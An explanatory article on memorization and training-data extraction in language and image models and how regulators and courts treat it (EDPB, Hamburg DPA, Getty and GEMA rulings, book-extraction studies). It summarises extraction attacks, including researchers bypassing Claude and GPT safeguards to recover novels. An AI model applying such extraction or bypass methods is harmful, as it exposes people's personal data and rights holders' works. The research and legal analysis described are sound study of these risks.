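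Hamburg's main argument is that tokens and the relationships between them do not serve to point to a particular person or a person's property. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they do. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model holds only mathematical relationships between such fragments.

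This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because the file stores only numbers that stand for letters. The file does contain personal data, because a computer can turn those numbers back into a name. Hamburg's data protection authority anticipated a similar comparison with encryption and replied that no key restores all of a model's training data. But that matters little to a person whose phone number comes out of a model. Researchers had recovered real people's contact details from GPT-2 without reconstructing its training set.

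The HmbBfDI considered extraction research and cited both the GPT-2 and ChatGPT papers. It first objected that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence. This objection is reasonable for a common name, but much less so for a full set of contact details.

Its second objection concerned the effort that extraction requires. Under EU case law, information does not count as personal data if identifying the person would take disproportionate time, cost and manpower, or would require illegal means. Hamburg thought that extraction attacks might meet both conditions. It noted that the $200 reported in the ChatGPT paper covered only the queries, not the expertise, working time or comparison with nine terabytes of text. It also suggested that deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might break German criminal law.

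The point about cost is accurate, but much of the work went into proving at scale that the outputs were copies. Someone checking a single phone number could call it or search the web for it, as the GPT-2 researchers did with their candidates. Hamburg also described extraction as something observed in *fine-tuned* models, which are given further training for specific tasks, but most of the models in these experiments had no such training.

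Hamburg quoted a heading from the GPT-2 paper, "Memorization Can Be Hard to Discover", to support its view that extraction takes great effort. In the scaling paper, Carlini and colleagues wrote that this difficulty protects people, because an attacker who needs the exact 100 tokens that precede a secret will probably never find them. They added that it also makes models harder to audit, because a developer can test a model, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

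### The European Data Protection Board's answer

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, to settle whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Irish authority noted that national authorities had no common position.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024, states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB also rejected the kind of reasoning Hamburg had applied to tokens, because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

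A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, as well as their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

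Hamburg and the EDPB therefore disagree about when the effort needed to extract data matters. Hamburg held that a model's contents do not relate to anyone, so the means available to an attacker make no difference. It discussed attacks mainly to answer an objection. For the EDPB, whether a model is anonymous depends largely on how likely an attack is to succeed. It described extraction research as "particularly dynamic" and wrote that such work shows that people can sometimes extract personal data by reasonably likely means, or come across it by accident. A footnote to that passage cites the GPT-2 paper, and a later footnote on inferring information from models cites the ChatGPT paper.

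The EDPB applies its standard to "any data subject", so a low average rate of memorization is not enough to meet it. A model that reproduced one person's private address on request could fail the standard even if it had memorized almost nothing else.

The developer has to supply the evidence, and should document how it selected and filtered its data, what it did to limit memorization, and how it tested the model, including for regurgitation. An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB added that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. In the ChatGPT experiment, for example, the usual test missed nearly all of the text that a different attack had recovered.

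The opinion also narrows Hamburg's claim that unlawful training does not affect later use. The EDPB accepts that claim for a model that is anonymous, since the GDPR would not apply to operating it. If the model still contains personal data, a company that adopts it should first appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully.

The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, but it does not examine any particular model. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), later opened a consultation on AI models. Its starting point was quite different from Hamburg's, as it stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

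### Getty Images in London and GEMA in Munich

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of copyrighted works. Both courts based their decisions on evidence, unlike the US judges who had let complaints proceed.

The High Court in London ruled on 4 November in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the British counterpart of Getty's US suit. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" under UK law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judge accepted expert evidence that diffusion models learn statistical patterns and do not store their training images. The experts pointed out that the training collection took up about 220 terabytes, while the model's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes.

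That ratio, like Mostaque's similar figures, means the model could not have stored every image, but it could still have stored a few. The judge accepted that memorization can happen, for example with heavily duplicated watermarks. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any of the copyrighted works in the case. The judge held that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and that the model's weights had never contained one.

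GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*).

The court cited three works, the 2020 GPT-2 paper first, for the general point that models can contain extractable training data. It based its finding about the nine songs on other evidence. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, using custom versions with online search switched off. The answers were not exact, but the judges found the songs clearly recognisable and too long and complex for the similarity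 to be a coincidence.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can do this, it submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained the outputs with simpler prompts.

OpenAI also argued that researchers use "memorization" only to mean that a model can generate text identical to its training data in response to certain inputs. This is close to how the scaling paper defines extractable text. The LG München I held that this ability is enough for copyright purposes if the output recognisably reproduces the lyrics. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards much of the original recording. The court did not require GEMA to locate the lyrics in the weights.

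GEMA also used the 1% figure, arguing that memorization was not a minor phenomenon because it affected at least 1% of training data. The judgment gives no source for this claim, but the figure matches the lower bound in the scaling paper. GEMA's claim has the same weakness as Meta's version, because Carlini and his co-authors had not tested OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training the model itself. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the outputs.

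Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* presents the two rulings as a sharp contrast, with the German one reflecting a stricter European approach. Taylor Wessing considers the courts' reasoning comparable and attributes the different results mainly to what each claimant could prove. The evidence favours Taylor Wessing's reading, since GEMA could show the model reproducing its songs and Getty could not show the same for its photographs. The courts may still differ on the law. The London judge asked whether the weights had ever stored a copy, while the Munich judges asked whether the model could reproduce the work. A London case with proof that a model had memorized a particular photograph would test whether those questions have different answers.

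The published Munich judgment lists an appeal at the city's Higher Regional Court but gives no date for a decision. Taylor Wessing expected that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

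## What Carlini says the papers do and do not show

In a March 2025 essay, eight months before the London and Munich courts ruled, Carlini addressed a hypothetical lawyer who plans to cite his papers. He wrote that the lawyer could draw one conclusion from them, which is that models sometimes output their training data, so their weights must encode that data somewhere.

Models sometimes reproduce their training data, so a company cannot truthfully claim that its model is unable to reproduce any training image. An author also cannot simply assert that a model reproduces an entire book word for word, which Carlini thought was probably false, though not technically impossible.

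A model's output is evidence that its weights contain training data only if the match is not a coincidence. Given an empty prompt, GPT-2 produced passages that exactly matched web pages, and Carlini calls the probability of that happening by chance astronomically low. He thinks pictures make the point easier to grasp, because nobody would attribute Stable Diffusion's copy of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait to luck.

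Reproducing short or predictable text is weaker evidence of memorization. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B, an open model, could exactly complete a list of medical abbreviations that appeared only once in its training data. This looked like memorization after a single exposure, but a version of the model saved before training reached the list produced the same words. A model that has learned what the abbreviations stand for can complete such a list without having memorized it, but general knowledge cannot explain a near-exact copy of a particular photograph.

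The same researchers examined how models encode the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much". They replaced parts of a model's internal state as it generated the sentence. Some of the final words depended on the prompt, and others only on the words the model had just produced. Prompts that replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys still led to the same ending. There was no single block of stored text, which fits Carlini's loose statement that the data is "somewhere, somehow" in the parameters.

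### Phone numbers, not poems

Carlini's cautions all follow from the purpose of the experiments. He worries, for example, that a hospital could train a model on patient records and release it, and an attacker could then query it for someone's medical history. Because such an attacker would want personal information rather than poems, the researchers looked for contact details and faces, while copyright lawyers usually care about expressive works. The boilerplate ChatGPT produced is good evidence for Carlini's warning to hospitals because it shows that a model can output the kind of data it was trained on, but it is poor evidence about novels.

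The researchers also tested the worst case, by writing prompts to make models leak or by supplying hundreds of tokens of the original text, which few customers would do. A hospital needs to know whether any attack works, but a court may want to know what ordinary users receive. Carlini writes that he has "no idea what this means for lawyers", referring to the finding that longer prompts recover more text.

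The papers report lower bounds on memorization rather than average rates. Carlini preferred a minimum that nobody could dispute to a best estimate, so he and his co-authors used strict tests that missed some real copies. The published numbers are hard to adjust for use in court because a lower bound understates how much a model has memorized, while a worst-case test can overstate how often users will see memorized material.

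Carlini also warns against applying one model's results to another. GPT-2 is tiny and poor by current standards, and he tells lawyers to study the model in their own case. His own results varied in ways he could not fully explain. ChatGPT reproduced training data at a much higher rate than earlier models, and Stable Diffusion seemed to memorize less than language models did. He suggests that a picture may take up as much room in a model as 10,000 to 100,000 words, but calls this "baseless conjecture".

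### 109 images out of how many?

In the essay, Carlini quotes a document he does not name, which argued that researchers had "largely failed" to extract expressive material. Its evidence was that only 109 of 175 million generated images (about 0.00006%) were copies or near-copies of training images.

Carlini replies that 175 million is the wrong number to divide by, because it counts 500 generated pictures for each of the 350,000 training images tested. Dividing 109 by 350,000 gives about 0.03%, which is 500 times the 0.00006% from dividing by 175 million. Using the corrected total of 107 doesn't change either percentage after rounding.

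The smaller percentage also mixes two kinds of count, dividing 109 distinct training images by 175 million outputs. The researchers looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical outputs, so the 109 extracted images imply about a thousand generated copies or more.

Even the 0.03% figure does not measure memorization of copyrighted art, because the researchers picked heavily duplicated images, whether or not they were art. The rate would probably have been lower with randomly selected images and higher with a looser test of similarity. Carlini writes that a study designed around copyright might have found much more memorization, but he does not know, because his team did not run one.

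He similarly criticizes people who cite the GPT-2 paper as evidence that a model memorized only 600 examples out of billions. Those 600 were about a third of the samples the researchers checked, and that third is not GPT-2's overall rate either, because they had picked the samples that looked most like copies.

Press reports on the Stable Diffusion paper used different denominators. Ars Technica gave both in an article excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*, and correctly used 350,000 to calculate 0.03%. It then argued that because the model is far smaller than its training set, any memorization must be "small, rare, and very difficult to accidentally extract". But a small model can still hold a few images that are easy to extract, and Lotz's name alone produced her portrait. The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates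 from training material* compared 103 close matches with the 175 million generated images.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, similarly took the 2022 scaling paper as evidence that memorization is rare. The firm's *Comments of a16z* (2023), submitted to the US Copyright Office, states that even sophisticated attacks had shown "extremely small rates of memorization". A footnote gives the rate as roughly 1% for models trained on de-duplicated data, but the main text omits that condition. Like Meta, the firm treated a lower bound as the actual rate.

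### Whole books

Later researchers searched for particular copyrighted works, which Carlini had not done. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the other half themselves, which included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

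They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, taking 100 tokens at each step. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = Pr(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × Pr(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × Pr(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

This product is usually tiny. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and his co-authors counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

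By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. It gives the share of each book that falls within passages the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, and the share within passages it would reproduce at least once in two attempts.

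| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

These results support Carlini's warning about generalizing from one model to another, and they give reason for similar caution about generalizing from one book to another. Larger models tend to memorize more, but that trend does not always hold for a single work. At the stricter threshold, Pythia had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 had.

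The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced nearly the whole novel. Carlini had been right not to rule out that a model could reproduce an entire book.

The models are unlikely to have reproduced book passages by chance, based on tests with text they could not have memorized. For four books published after Llama was trained, only standard copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, also reproduced only widely copied quotations from the book the researchers describe.

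Because of these findings, a company can no longer rely on a low average rate of memorization to show that its model has not memorized a particular plaintiff's novel. The findings will also make it harder for authors who want to sue as a class to argue that a model memorized all their books to the same extent.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, for *Harry Potter* they recovered 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two.

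The researchers used different settings for each system, so the scores cannot be used to rank the four companies' models. *Harry Potter* was also unusual, as most of the experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. The researchers obtained almost the full text of four books from Claude, two in copyright and two in the public domain. By late November 2025, Anthropic, where Carlini now works, no longer offered the Claude model they tested in its Claude app.

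*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind that figure cannot support it. The method counted any match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, across 100 outputs for every excerpt, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" would count. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words and the 2022 scaling paper at about 25.

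The prompts in that study were also detailed summaries, about half as long as the original excerpts and often containing exact phrases from them. The researchers discarded overlaps of five words or more between prompt and output, but they did not run the same tests on unfamiliar text to see how many matches had causes other than memorization. Cooper has helped develop competing measures, but the objection to five-word matches does not depend on which measure is better. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copies, some of them hundreds of words long, and thinks it very plausible that further training can expose large amounts of memorized text.

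Cooper decided to publish the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper. Eighteen months after Carlini's essay, plaintiffs were still looking for a single percentage to put in a complaint.

### Ordinary requests

AI companies have often responded to extraction research by saying that normal users do not behave like attackers. Carlini helped Aerni, Rando and colleagues test how models respond to ordinary requests in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), published four months before his essay. The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 such requests, including for a travel blog post or a software tutorial, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches to the models' responses.

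Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, far below the 50-token standard for extraction, and many of the matches were stock phrases. The figure therefore does not mean that 15% of a chatbot's writing infringes copyright.

Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million similar requests a day would produce about a hundred 1,000-character matches daily. Many might be technical boilerplate, since the longest match in the study came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server.

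Explanatory writing overlapped with web text three to ten times as much as creative writing did. Half of the short stories written for one set of prompts contained no 50-character match. These results help the companies somewhat, because fiction is closer to what copyright protects most strongly. They do not cover requests for a particular song or novel, like the simple questions that produced lyrics in the GEMA case.

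The researchers also measured how much human writing overlaps with the web. For stories and explanations, the typical human text had no 50-character match, and the models had more overlap on average. Film reviews were an exception, because some human reviewers had plagiarised. In another test, where the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training data ended as for later ones, so some of it comes from memorization rather than common phrasing.

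### When a model counts as a copy

Carlini does not say whether any of this breaks the law. He has opinions about how copyright should apply to AI, but tells lawyers to ignore them because he has no training in law or in the social effects of technology. He leaves lawyers to argue over whether it matters that nobody built the model to reproduce its training data, and whether the people responsible are those who trained it, used it, offered it to the public or assembled the dataset. He advises them to gather their own evidence, and recommends legal research by his co-author Katherine Lee with A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann.

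In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) count a work as memorized if someone could reconstruct a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law. On this view, the copy is made during training, even if no user ever asks for the work, and a filter that blocks the output does not remove it.

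Llama 3.1 needed only a few words to produce a novel of more than 300 pages, so nearly all of the text must have come from its weights. This counters the argument that the user's prompt is to blame, which OpenAI made when *The New York Times* sued it over articles that ChatGPT reproduced. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead article, if you measure it at exactly the right point and translate the length into English. But the measuring instructions would have to supply the whole article, unlike the short prompt given to Llama.

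Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether such copies infringe or how judges should decide pending cases. They cite Carlini's essay as a reason to be cautious about drawing legal conclusions from technical findings.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept the same technical facts but predict a narrower legal rule. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law, but they think it is the most likely outcome under the current statute, which was not written for a machine that might or might not produce a work when prompted.

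If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, making or downloading the model can infringe copyright even if no output does. If the weights contain only information that the model can use to assemble the work when prompted, the output may infringe, but the model itself probably does not.

Llama 3.1 would probably count as a copy of *Harry Potter* under both approaches. The results could differ for a long passage that a model reproduces once in 1,000 attempts. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition depends on whether reconstruction is possible, so the passage could qualify. Under the rule that Lemley and Cooper predict, a court might well decide that a process requiring a thousand attempts is not straightforward.

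That rule could also produce different results for the same weights as extraction techniques improve. Cooper and colleagues report that newer techniques can often recover a nearly exact version of such a passage in one attempt. Safeguards create a similar difficulty, since researchers obtained most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini on request but had to defeat Claude's protections first. A court would have to decide whether "straightforward" means straightforward for an ordinary customer or for a skilled researcher.

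Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discloses that he used to represent AI companies in several of the cases the article covers, including *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and says he had no clients as of July 2026. A narrow definition of a copy would help companies like those he represented, though the article criticises the rule it predicts. Cooper, who co-wrote both legal analyses, worked at Microsoft Research after completing the first. Microsoft is a defendant in the *Times* case.
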